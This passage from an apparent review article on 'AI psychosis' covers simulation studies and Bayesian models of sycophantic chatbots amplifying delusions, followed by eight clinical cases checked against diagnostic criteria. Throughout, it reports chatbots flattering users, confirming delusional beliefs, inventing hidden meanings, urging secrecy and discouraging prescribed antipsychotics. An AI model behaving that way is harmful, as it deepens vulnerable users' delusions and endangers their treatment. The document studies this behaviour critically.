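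Gralnick's imposed subtype is the closest of his four to the chatbot case, with the chatbot as the secondary. The chatbot takes up the user's idea with little resistance, and separation removes the belief completely, because a new conversation without stored memories contains no trace of it. Some chatbots object at first, and Pierre describes users who push back against these safeguards. These cases are closer to the communicated subtype, in which the secondary resists for a long time. The simultaneous subtype fits Pierre's description of joint construction, but it requires two people who fall ill together, and the induced subtype requires two who are already psychotic. These comparisons don't help a doctor predict whether the user will recover, because the imposed and communicated subtypes differ in what happens to the secondary, which here is the chatbot.

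### How a belief could grow in conversation

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, who call it bidirectional belief amplification. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and have seen something similar in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. The process has five steps:

1. A user tells the chatbot about a worry, for example that colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose.
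2. The chatbot is sycophantic, so it treats the worry as reasonable.
3. The user takes this as a second opinion from someone knowledgeable and sympathetic, and becomes more convinced. People give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, and more still if they have come to see the chatbot as a friend.
4. The user's next message states the suspicion more strongly.
5. The chatbot's next reply builds on the stronger suspicion and on its own earlier agreement, so it goes further as well.

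The cycle then repeats. A user who spends more time with the chatbot may also see less of people who would question the belief. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber". They expect the risk to be greatest for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and for socially anxious or lonely people, who may prefer a companion that cannot reject them.

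Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by simulating conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with one playing the user and the other the chatbot. Their initial preprint (2025) describes the design. They wrote five user profiles with different paranoid beliefs about the workplace and six chatbot profiles that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each pairing. Every conversation began with the missed lunch and lasted ten turns. A separate copy of the model then rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

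Dohnány and colleagues tested whether paranoia in one message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, controlling for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier paranoia. They found an effect in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user (p < 0.001 for both).

The user's effect on the chatbot is the more informative result, because a real chatbot model was adapting to what it received. The chatbot's effect on the user is not evidence about people, because the "user" was also a language model. Such a model generates text to fit what came before, so it would probably have drifted towards the chatbot's tone whether or not a human would. The same model also did the rating. Some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia, on the assumption that a long conversation could produce the same behaviour.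 Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and present the work as groundwork for controlled tests.

### Influence in real conversations

Real chat logs provide better evidence. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. They found the 19 through media contacts and a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

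Mehta and colleagues compared two statistical models of these labels. In the two-way model, a delusional message from either side could make later delusional messages from both sides more likely. The one-way model was identical except that chatbots had no influence on users. The two-way model fitted far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). The one-way model should have fitted about as well if the chatbots had merely echoed people whose delusions were developing anyway.

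They also estimated how strong each kind of influence was and how long it lasted:

| Influence of delusional messages | Strength (coefficient) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

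The last column combines strength, duration and how often delusional messages occurred. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion, while an increase of 0.24 raises them by about a quarter. So a user's delusional message had a large effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once, and the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones, meaning that a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to go on doing so. On these figures, a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies matters more than its agreement with users, which gets the blame in most public discussion.

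This does not prove that the chatbots made anyone worse. The method tests whether earlier messages help to predict later ones, and something else, such as a manic episode that builds over an evening, could cause both. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment to settle the question would be unethical, since it would mean trying to provoke delusions. The labels are also rough, because human raters agreed only moderately on which messages endorsed a delusion, and people can write things they only half believe. The labelling model also read the three messages before each new one, so an error about one message could spread to the next and look like influence. And because all 19 people had had fairly severe delusional episodes, the study can't show how common this pattern is in long conversations.

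### Why agreement can mislead a rational user

A flattering chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if that person mistakes its agreement for independent evidence.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her employer is secretly watching her home. She tells a chatbot, which agrees with her. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if her suspicion is true as if it is false. On that assumption, she should double the odds from 1:99 to 2:99 under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each further agreeing reply doubles them again. After seven replies the odds are 128:99, a probability of about 56%, and after ten the probability is about 91%. Her arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have agreed whether or not her suspicion was true, so its replies are not evidence and she should still be at 1%.

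Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result. If a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's current guess, and the user believes the examples are a fair sample of the world, then beliefs averaged over many such users get no closer to the truth, while each user becomes more and more confident in the guess they started with.

They then ran an experiment with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each round, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Of the people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary chatbot, about as few as with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses (8.4%). The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much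 as chatbots told to be agreeable did. The task took about five minutes and participants had little reason to care about the answer, so this is evidence of misplaced confidence, not of delusion.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a whole conversation. It concerns a claim, H, that is either true or false. In their example the truth is that vaccines are safe, and the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation then goes as follows:

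1. The user states an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. With probability π, which is its rate of sycophancy, it gives whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make one up. Otherwise it picks one of the two real headlines at random.
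4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, P(H | report) ∝ P(report | H) × P(H). In words, she multiplies her old belief in each possibility by how likely the report would be if that possibility were true.

At first the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the claim, which happens once she has had 12 more reports for it than against it.

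The chatbot in this model supports whatever the user said last, whereas the one in the illustration always pushes the same way. Chance early in the conversation can therefore send the user towards either the truth or the false claim. A user who gave the false claim a 1% chance would hardly ever voice it, and the chatbot would spend most of the conversation confirming the truth. The model is therefore better at explaining how an undecided person becomes certain than how an outlandish idea first takes hold.

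Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare; the model's numbers imply a rate below 1%. The rate was significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. At that point the replies contain no information about the world, so the user's first opinion decides the outcome. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so sycophancy adds to the harm of false statements alone.

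They then restricted the chatbot to true statements. This reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased, because the chatbot could choose which truth to report. When the user voices the false claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two real headlines supports it, compared with 40% for a headline picked at random. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot is more likely than not to push her further from the truth.

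Warning the user also helped, making spirals much rarer. The warned user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chose what to report, but had to work out from the replies how often it was sycophantic. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the pattern was so obvious that the user soon stopped relying on the chatbot.

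Oddly, once users had been warned, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous to them than one that could invent things. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

The user in this model is confidently wrong, but "delusional" is too strong a word for her because enough contrary evidence would still change her mind. The model also gives her no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and its numbers are plausible guesses. Chandra and colleagues say it leaves out other common features of these cases, such as excessive use and withdrawal from other people. The model does show that a chatbot can make someone very sure of a false claim without any fault in that person's reasoning. That would explain a crank belief at least as well as a psychotic one.

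### Whether anything is shared

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that only the user is deluded, because a chatbot believes nothing and only repeats the user's own idea.

Supporters of the comparison mostly agree that the chatbot has no beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues use the word "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs. In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) assume that chatbots have no consciousness or understanding, and conclude that user and chatbot share a "relational form" rather than a belief. The conversation looks like a relationship, with sympathy and apparent memory, but only the user experiences it.

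Brosnahan and Lipińska think this explains why disclaimers often fail. The user feels understood, although nobody is there to understand them. Leaving feels like breaking off a relationship, but to stay, the user has to ignore what the chatbot is. Some users resolve this conflict by deciding that the chatbot is a real person who is being suppressed. They could then take a message such as "I am only a language model" as further evidence of the suppression. This is a philosophical argument and not a finding about patients, but it fits the common belief that a particular chatbot has woken up.

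Osler instead argues that a delusion can extend beyond one person's head. According to the theory of distributed cognition, thinking can extend across a person and the things they think with. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. The notebook is part of how Otto remembers, even though it has no memories itself. In the same way, a chatbot could be part of a person's delusion without believing anything.

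The paper's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For weeks he had discussed his plans with "Sarai", a chatbot companion on the app Replika. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. Sarai replied that it was impressed, that his plan was wise and that he was well trained. Osler argues that Sarai did more than a notebook containing the plan would have, because Chail treated it as a girlfriend, and people rely on one another to confirm what is real.

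Osler also speculates that Sarai's agreement helped lead Chail to act on his delusion, since most people with delusions never do. One case can't show this, because Chail was also depressed and hearing voices, and he might have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

The theory is not much help with classification. Osler deliberately uses "delusion" in a broad sense that also covers people who are not ill, such as someone who gets a chatbot to agree that a break-up was all the other person's fault. A psychiatrist needs to tell that person apart from Chail. And even if a delusion extends across a user and a chatbot, only the user can be diagnosed or treated.

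Chatbots add to a user's idea, which counts against the claim that they only return it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, cite press reports about a man who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, chatbots were influenced more, on average, by their own earlier messages than by what the user had just written, which is not what we would expect if they only echoed the user.

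A better human comparison might be a husband who humours his deluded wife to keep the peace. He doesn't share her belief, so nobody would diagnose folie à deux. But his agreement could still make her more certain, especially if he invented a few details.

### What would test the comparison

The comparison with folie à deux is most useful if it predicts something that a diagnosis of ordinary psychosis does not. If a chatbot keeps a user's belief going, as a primary does for some secondaries, the belief should weaken within weeks after the user stops using the chatbot, even without antipsychotics, and return if the user goes back. If the user is more like a primary, stopping should help less, because the illness has other causes.

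There is very little evidence so far. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published the first clinical case of new psychosis linked to a chatbot. According to Augustin and colleagues, the patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotics and returning to the chatbot, so either change could explain the relapse. People who give up chatbots by themselves are not a good test either, since they may quit because they have already begun to doubt their beliefs.

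A proper study would measure how firmly users hold the belief before and after a break from the chatbot, in people well enough to wait safely for medication. The break should last longer than the week that doctors in Kozhikode allowed the son in their case. Users who stop may also sleep more and spend more time with other people, which could explain any improvement. A second group could therefore keep talking to a chatbot that neither supports nor disputes the belief. If both groups improved equally, the likely cause of harm would be the earlier chatbot's agreement, whereas if only those who stopped improved, lost sleep and isolation would be more plausible causes.

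Other tests don't require patients. For example, researchers could replay real transcripts with the chatbot's own delusional replies removed. Based on the figures from Mehta and colleagues, the chatbot's next reply should then be much less likely to endorse the delusion. Mehta and colleagues already recommend replaying real transcripts to test how safe chatbots are.

Clinicians could also ask patients about their chatbot conversations. Dohnány and colleagues suggest asking whether the chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, and how this affected the patient's confidence. They do not include asking who raised the idea first, which would help show whether the patient is more like a primary or a secondary. Patients may not remember, but clinicians could usually find out from the chat log.

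## Published clinical cases against the criteria for psychotic disorders

Newspaper stories and chat logs rarely include a psychiatric examination, so we need published clinical cases to find out whether people with "AI psychosis" have a disorder that psychiatrists already recognise. Few exist, and the eight discussed here appeared between 2025 and August 2026. All eight patients had, or very probably had, a recognised disorder. The chatbot was never the only plausible trigger, though it came close to being the only one in the case of a Danish student with mania.

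### Criteria and durations

The table gives the main requirements for six diagnoses in DSM-5-TR, the current American manual.

| Diagnosis | Symptoms | Duration | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief psychotic disorder | At least one of delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech | One day to just under a month | Full return to earlier functioning; no mood episode, substance or illness explains it better |
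| Delusional disorder | One or more delusions, without ever having the symptoms required for schizophrenia | At least one month | Functioning fairly normal apart from the delusion; any mood episodes are short by comparison |
| Schizophrenia | Two of delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, disorganised behaviour and negative symptoms (such as loss of motivation), including at least one of the first three | One month of these symptoms within at least six months of illness | A clear fall in functioning |
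| Mania with psychotic features | Elevated, expansive or irritable mood with raised energy, three of seven further signs (four if the mood is only irritable), and delusions or hallucinations | One week, or less if the patient needs hospital care | No substance or illness explains it |
| Substance-induced psychotic disorder | Delusions or hallucinations | Starts during or soon after use or withdrawal, and usually ends within about a month | The substance can cause such symptoms |
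| Psychotic disorder due to another medical condition | Prominent delusions or hallucinations | No minimum | Evidence that the illness directly causes the symptoms, and not only during delirium |

The seven signs of mania are grandiosity, less need for sleep, talkativeness, racing thoughts, distractibility, increased activity or agitation, and reckless behaviour. Delirium is fluctuating confusion with a physical cause, such as an infection.

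Clinicians usually check first whether a substance or physical illness is causing the psychosis, because either may need urgent treatment. Next they look for a mood episode, because delusions that occur only during mania are diagnosed as part of bipolar disorder. They separate the remaining diagnoses largely by how long the symptoms last. Schizophreniform disorder, for example, has the symptoms of schizophrenia but lasts between one and six months. A diagnosis made in the first few weeks is therefore provisional, and a case report that ends when the patient leaves hospital may give the wrong diagnosis.

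The international manual, ICD-11, sets different limits. It requires only one month of symptoms for schizophrenia but usually three for delusional disorder, and its category for short psychoses covers up to three months. A psychosis that clears up after six weeks fits that category but lasts too long for the American category of brief psychotic disorder.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that cases reported in the press look more like schizophrenia than delusional disorder, because the delusions are often bizarre (they could not possibly be true) and the person's daily life is badly affected. The first reason relies on an old definition, since the American manual has allowed bizarre delusions in delusional disorder since 2013. The effect on daily life is a better reason, but severe mania also disrupts people's lives, and mania is common in the clinical cases.

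### Drugs and poisoning

The clearest diagnosis is that of a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia and hallucinations after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide, apparently after consulting ChatGPT. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* reports that his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after he stopped taking it, and his doctors weaned him off the antipsychotic risperidone before he left hospital. DSM-5-TR counts a toxin as a substance, so this is a substance-induced psychosis. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not check what ChatGPT had told him. Even if its advice led him to take bromide, the psychosis came from the bromide rather than the conversation, and a bad website could have done the same harm.

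*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose delusions were all about AI, though he had a history of psychosis induced by anabolic steroids and cannabis. He used AI tools for freelance writing on what he called "quantum research" and to generate symbols, one of which reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. His father said he was working longer and longer hours and hardly sleeping. After a disagreement with his parents, he went to a hotel, where he felt that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work and called the police. Laboratory tests supported his father's account that he was using cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone. He declined admission, did not meet the state's criteria for compulsory admission, and left the emergency department the next day.

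The patient probably had a substance-induced psychosis, but this is unconfirmed. Confirming it would require his symptoms to clear up after he stopped taking the drugs, and the report ends too early to show whether they did. Caldwell and Ho suggest that his AI work reduced his sleep and so made his symptoms worse. They don't quote any of the chatbot's replies, so readers can't tell from the report whether it agreed with his beliefs.

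*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) provides much fuller evidence. The patient was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over six nights he slept about five hours in total. He was euphoric, talked fast and approached strangers. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. He was also having long conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration".

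The transcript begins after the drug use and continues until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and praised him for checking. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

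The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. He then accepted olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had weakened. He later spent six weeks in a private unit, where he was still hypomanic (mildly manic) at first. He stopped taking olanzapine there but recovered anyway. He also reported that the same prompt, given to a different language model, produced a suggestion to speak to a healthcare professional.

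Shah and Morrin diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features, and they consider the drugs a more likely cause than the chatbot. The onset fits this diagnosis well, but the length of the illness fits less well, because the patient's raised mood seems to have lasted more than a month after the event. DSM-5-TR counts that as evidence of an illness independent of the drugs. He may have bipolar disorder, which Shah and Morrin say only long-term follow-up could confirm.

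### Mania without illegal drugs

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a slight fever and a fast heartbeat. She had pressured speech and delusions of grandeur, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had also been consuming high-caffeine energy drinks.

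When her parents took away her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it, and she called it "a replacement friend".

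The fever and confusion made it especially important to rule out delirium. Extensive tests found no underlying physical disease, although she probably had a virus. With olanzapine, a short course of benzodiazepines (sedatives) and intensive treatment at home, her manic symptoms disappeared within three weeks. About two months after she first came to the hospital, she had a depressive episode and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Mood disorders ran in her family, and she had been anxious and depressed before. This is one of the firmer diagnoses among the eight, because the later depression fits bipolar disorder. She also heard voices, whereas the pattern in press accounts is delusions without hallucinations.

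*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) presents the strongest case for a chatbot effect. The patient was a Danish man in his twenties who was writing his master's thesis. He took no drugs, and neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night. He was under some stress from the thesis, a foot injury and an illness in the family.

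The patient had used ChatGPT only for mundane tasks. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later. Over about four weeks of more intense use, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs, connected them to news events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He wrote to several politicians.

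He entered hospital voluntarily, but staff injected him with the sedative lorazepam against his will. He kept using ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs. The doctors prescribed olanzapine for him to take at home, but he never took it. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions, and at seven months he was working full time with no symptoms. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic when he left the ward but had known what to say to get out.

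The diagnosis is less certain than the title suggests. On the ward he was talkative, irritable and more active than usual, but without a clearly elevated mood or a reduced need for sleep. His doctors considered an acute psychotic disorder as well as mania. They settled on mania only months later, when they read the chat log and saw how grandiose his beliefs had been. If his mood was only irritable, DSM-5-TR requires four further signs of mania. Grandiosity, talkativeness and increased activity make three, and his "unrestrained behaviour" might count as the fourth. But he remembered the conversations as exhilarating, which suggests an expansive mood that the ward staff missed. If he did not have mania, the most likely alternative is delusional disorder, because his delusions probably lasted too long for brief psychotic disorder.

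Mania is also one of two plausible diagnoses for the 26-year-old woman described by Pierre and colleagues. She was a "practicing medical professional" with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had been on call and had what she called a 36-hour sleep deficit when she began using GPT-4o. During another sleepless night, she pressed it for information about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She thought he might have left a digital version of himself for her to find.

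ChatGPT's replies to the woman included a warning that it could never replace her dead brother. But they also included a list of traces of him online, a statement that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and an assurance that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, with pressured speech and rapidly changing ideas. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. She recovered on the antipsychotic cariprazine and went home after seven days. Her diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

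Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted venlafaxine and methylphenidate. Three months later, after she lost more sleep to air travel, the delusions about her brother returned, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She had gone back to using ChatGPT, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". According to Pierre and colleagues, these delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. She spent three days in hospital and recovered again.

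Pierre and colleagues think her hospital admissions fit either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep. Her medicines are another possible cause, because stimulants can cause psychosis and antidepressants can trigger mania. She also said she had long been prone to magical thinking.

### Psychosis without clear mania or drugs

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was psychotic before his heavy chatbot use began. He had a history of social anxiety. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. A first-episode psychosis programme prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, but he had improved little after six weeks. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which he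 described as the only person who understood him. The chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

His doctors switched him to monthly injections of the same drug. They told him Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but did not argue about whether Noah was right. With his agreement, they also deleted the chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory and limited his use of it to short supervised tasks. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

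First-episode psychosis is a stage of illness, not a DSM disorder. The patient's illness lasted too long for brief psychotic disorder. Delusional disorder, schizophreniform disorder and early schizophrenia remain possible, because the report does not establish how far his withdrawal and odd behaviour went beyond the delusion. The chatbot probably prolonged his illness by getting him to miss doses. This harm is serious, but explaining it does not require a theory of how chatbots cause delusions, because a friend who distrusted medicine could have given him the same advice.

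*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a case in which the chatbot was much more closely involved in the delusion. A 30-year-old software developer with a two-year-old child had begun using a chatbot about a year earlier to talk about her unhappy marriage. Her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. The replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she decided he must be secretly writing them. Later she also feared surveillance and felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

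She had no psychiatric history, though her mother had had depression. She did not misuse drugs, and tests ruled out a neurological cause. She was short of sleep, worried about her child's repeated infections and under pressure to return to a demanding job. She recovered over several weeks with an antipsychotic, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. Treuer and Incze do not say how long the delusion lasted, so her illness could have been brief psychotic disorder or delusional disorder. Her decline at work counts somewhat against delusional disorder.

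### The cases side by side

| Patient | History | Sleep | Substances | Chatbot use | Main symptoms | Diagnosis | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 60 | None reported | Not reported | Sodium bromide | Apparently sought health advice | Paranoia, hallucinations | Bromide poisoning | Recovered after stopping bromide |
| Man, 41 | Substance-induced psychosis, anxiety | Very little | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone | Long working hours | Delusions of persecution, reference and grandeur | Substance-induced psychosis | Left after a day; outcome unknown |
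| Man, 30s | None | About 5 hours in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | Long conversations after the drug use | Euphoria, pressured speech, grandiose delusions | Substance-induced mania with psychotic features | Recovered over some two months, at the end without antipsychotics |
| Girl, 13 | Anxiety and depressive symptoms; family mood disorder | Total insomnia for a week | Caffeinated energy drinks | Thousands of messages in three months | Grandiose delusions, voices, confusion | Bipolar disorder | Mania ended in three weeks; depression followed |
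| Man, 20s | None | About 8 hours a night | None | Intense for one to three months | Grandiose delusions, irritability, talkativeness | Single manic episode with psychotic symptoms | Recovered without antipsychotics; well at seven months |
| Woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety, attention-deficit disorder | Two nights with little or none | Prescribed stimulant and antidepressant | Intense for a night | Delusions about her dead brother, agitation, pressured speech | Unspecified psychosis, possibly bipolar disorder | Recovered; one relapse at three months |
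| Man, 19 | Social anxiety | Not reported | Not reported | Hours a day, mostly after diagnosis | Delusions of reference, withdrawal | First-episode psychosis | Improved over three months with injections and less use |
| Woman, 30 | None; mother had depression | Chronic lack of sleep | None | About a year, rising to hours a day | Delusions about her husband and surveillance | First-episode psychosis | Recovered over weeks with treatment and less use |

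Four of the eight patients have a reasonably specific diagnosis: bromide poisoning, bipolar disorder, mania with psychotic symptoms and substance-induced mania. The other four were clearly psychotic, but their reports lack the information on duration or follow-up needed to choose between existing disorders. None of them would need a new diagnostic category, because the manuals already have residual and provisional diagnoses for patients whose illness is at an early stage.

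The chatbot was not the only evident trigger in any of these cases. The Danish student's case comes closest, since stress was the only other possible trigger his doctors found, and most students under stress do not become psychotic. The software developer's case comes next, though she was also badly short of sleep. Drugs, medicines, poisoning, an earlier psychosis or a family history of mood disorder complicate the other six cases.

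Larger case counts in the literature can be misleading. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but these are publications. One is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, another is a review of 36 press stories, and several are conceptual articles that describe no patients.

Their table also includes a case series by Altinisik and colleagues on three autistic people. One is a 30-year-old man who was hospitalized three times for mania with psychotic features. He closely resembles Jacob Irwin, whose story Futurism retold from *The Wall Street Journal*. Irwin told ChatGPT that he wasn't eating or sleeping and asked whether he was unwell, and it answered, "Not by any clinical standard." Doctors then diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. If they are the same man, adding the series to the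 press stories would count him twice, though he would still be another case of mania with lost sleep.

### Sleep loss and mania as routes to delusion

Five of the eight patients had lost a lot of sleep by the time they became psychotic. Several days without sleep can bring on hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people, and lost sleep can trigger mania in people prone to bipolar disorder. Staying up for five hours a night with a chatbot could therefore contribute to psychosis in a teenager, even if the chatbot never agrees with a false belief.

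The cases differ in whether sleep loss or chatbot use came first. Only the 26-year-old woman had clearly lost sleep, from being on call, before she turned to the chatbot. The man who had taken psilocybin stopped sleeping at about the time his long conversations began. For the other three, long or late sessions seem to have contributed to their lack of sleep.

Insomnia and mania can both shorten sleep, but a person with insomnia wants to sleep and feels exhausted, whereas a person with mania may sleep three hours and feel rested. Insomnia can help bring on mania, but a reduced need for sleep usually means that mania has already started. Most of these reports record how little the patient slept but not whether they felt tired.

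Three patients had a diagnosis of mania or bipolar disorder, and the 26-year-old woman may have had mania too. None of the reports dates the first change in mood, so it is unclear whether the mania came before the heavy chatbot use. The girl had been sending messages for three months before her week of acute illness, and the student's use increased well before his admission. This suggests that chatbot use came first for both, but hypomania can go unnoticed for weeks, and it makes people talk and write more.

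In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) proposes four ways in which a chatbot might contribute to mania: by reinforcing high mood and self-esteem, by keeping pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness, by fuelling hypersexuality, and by reducing the user's sleep. He thinks these probably matter more for mania than the reinforcement of false beliefs.

If he is right, a chatbot that disputed every grandiose claim could still worsen mania by keeping the user excited and typing until dawn. Disputing the user's beliefs should make a chatbot much safer in the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, where it does harm by agreeing with a suspicion. The Danish student doesn't fit the sleep explanation, though the praise he received for his supposedly groundbreaking ideas fits the first of the four mechanisms.

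### Why a case report cannot show cause

To know whether a chatbot caused someone's illness, we would have to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Munkholm and Østergaard acknowledge this, but they still "fully agree" with their patient, who is sure that he would never have become ill without ChatGPT. Their confidence seems too high, because bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, many patients have no affected relatives, and a first episode can follow ordinary stress. Seven months without symptoms cannot rule out the disorder either, because episodes may be years apart.

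Coincidence is a serious possibility because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. At a typical estimate of about 25 first psychoses per 100,000 people each year, around 200,000 of those users would develop one annually even if chatbots had no effect. Some would be previously healthy students with no family history, and many would have talked to ChatGPT in the weeks before they became ill.

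The illness may also cause the chatbot use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychosis often use search engines to ask about their delusional experiences, and can now ask chatbots instead. Treuer and Incze accept that people who are lonely or becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot, in which case heavy use would be an early sign of the illness.

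Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat log that the chatbot had helped to form their patient's delusion in her first episode. They also give the fullest argument against a chatbot effect. If chatbots only encourage delusions that people already have, they write, the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal", and the press coverage could be a moral panic about a new technology. They cite the patient's second episode, but not her first, in support of this argument.

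Doctors can learn more about cause from a single patient if they remove the suspected cause, see whether the symptoms fade, and then see whether they return on exposure. They often reason this way about the side effects of drugs. None of these eight cases allows a clean test of conversation with a chatbot:

- The man who had taken psilocybin lost access to ChatGPT while he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping more and no longer using drugs.
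- The 19-year-old cut down on Noah at the same time as he started injections.
- The software developer reduced her use while taking an antipsychotic and catching up on sleep.
- The 26-year-old woman relapsed after she returned to ChatGPT, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted two other medicines and lost sleep.

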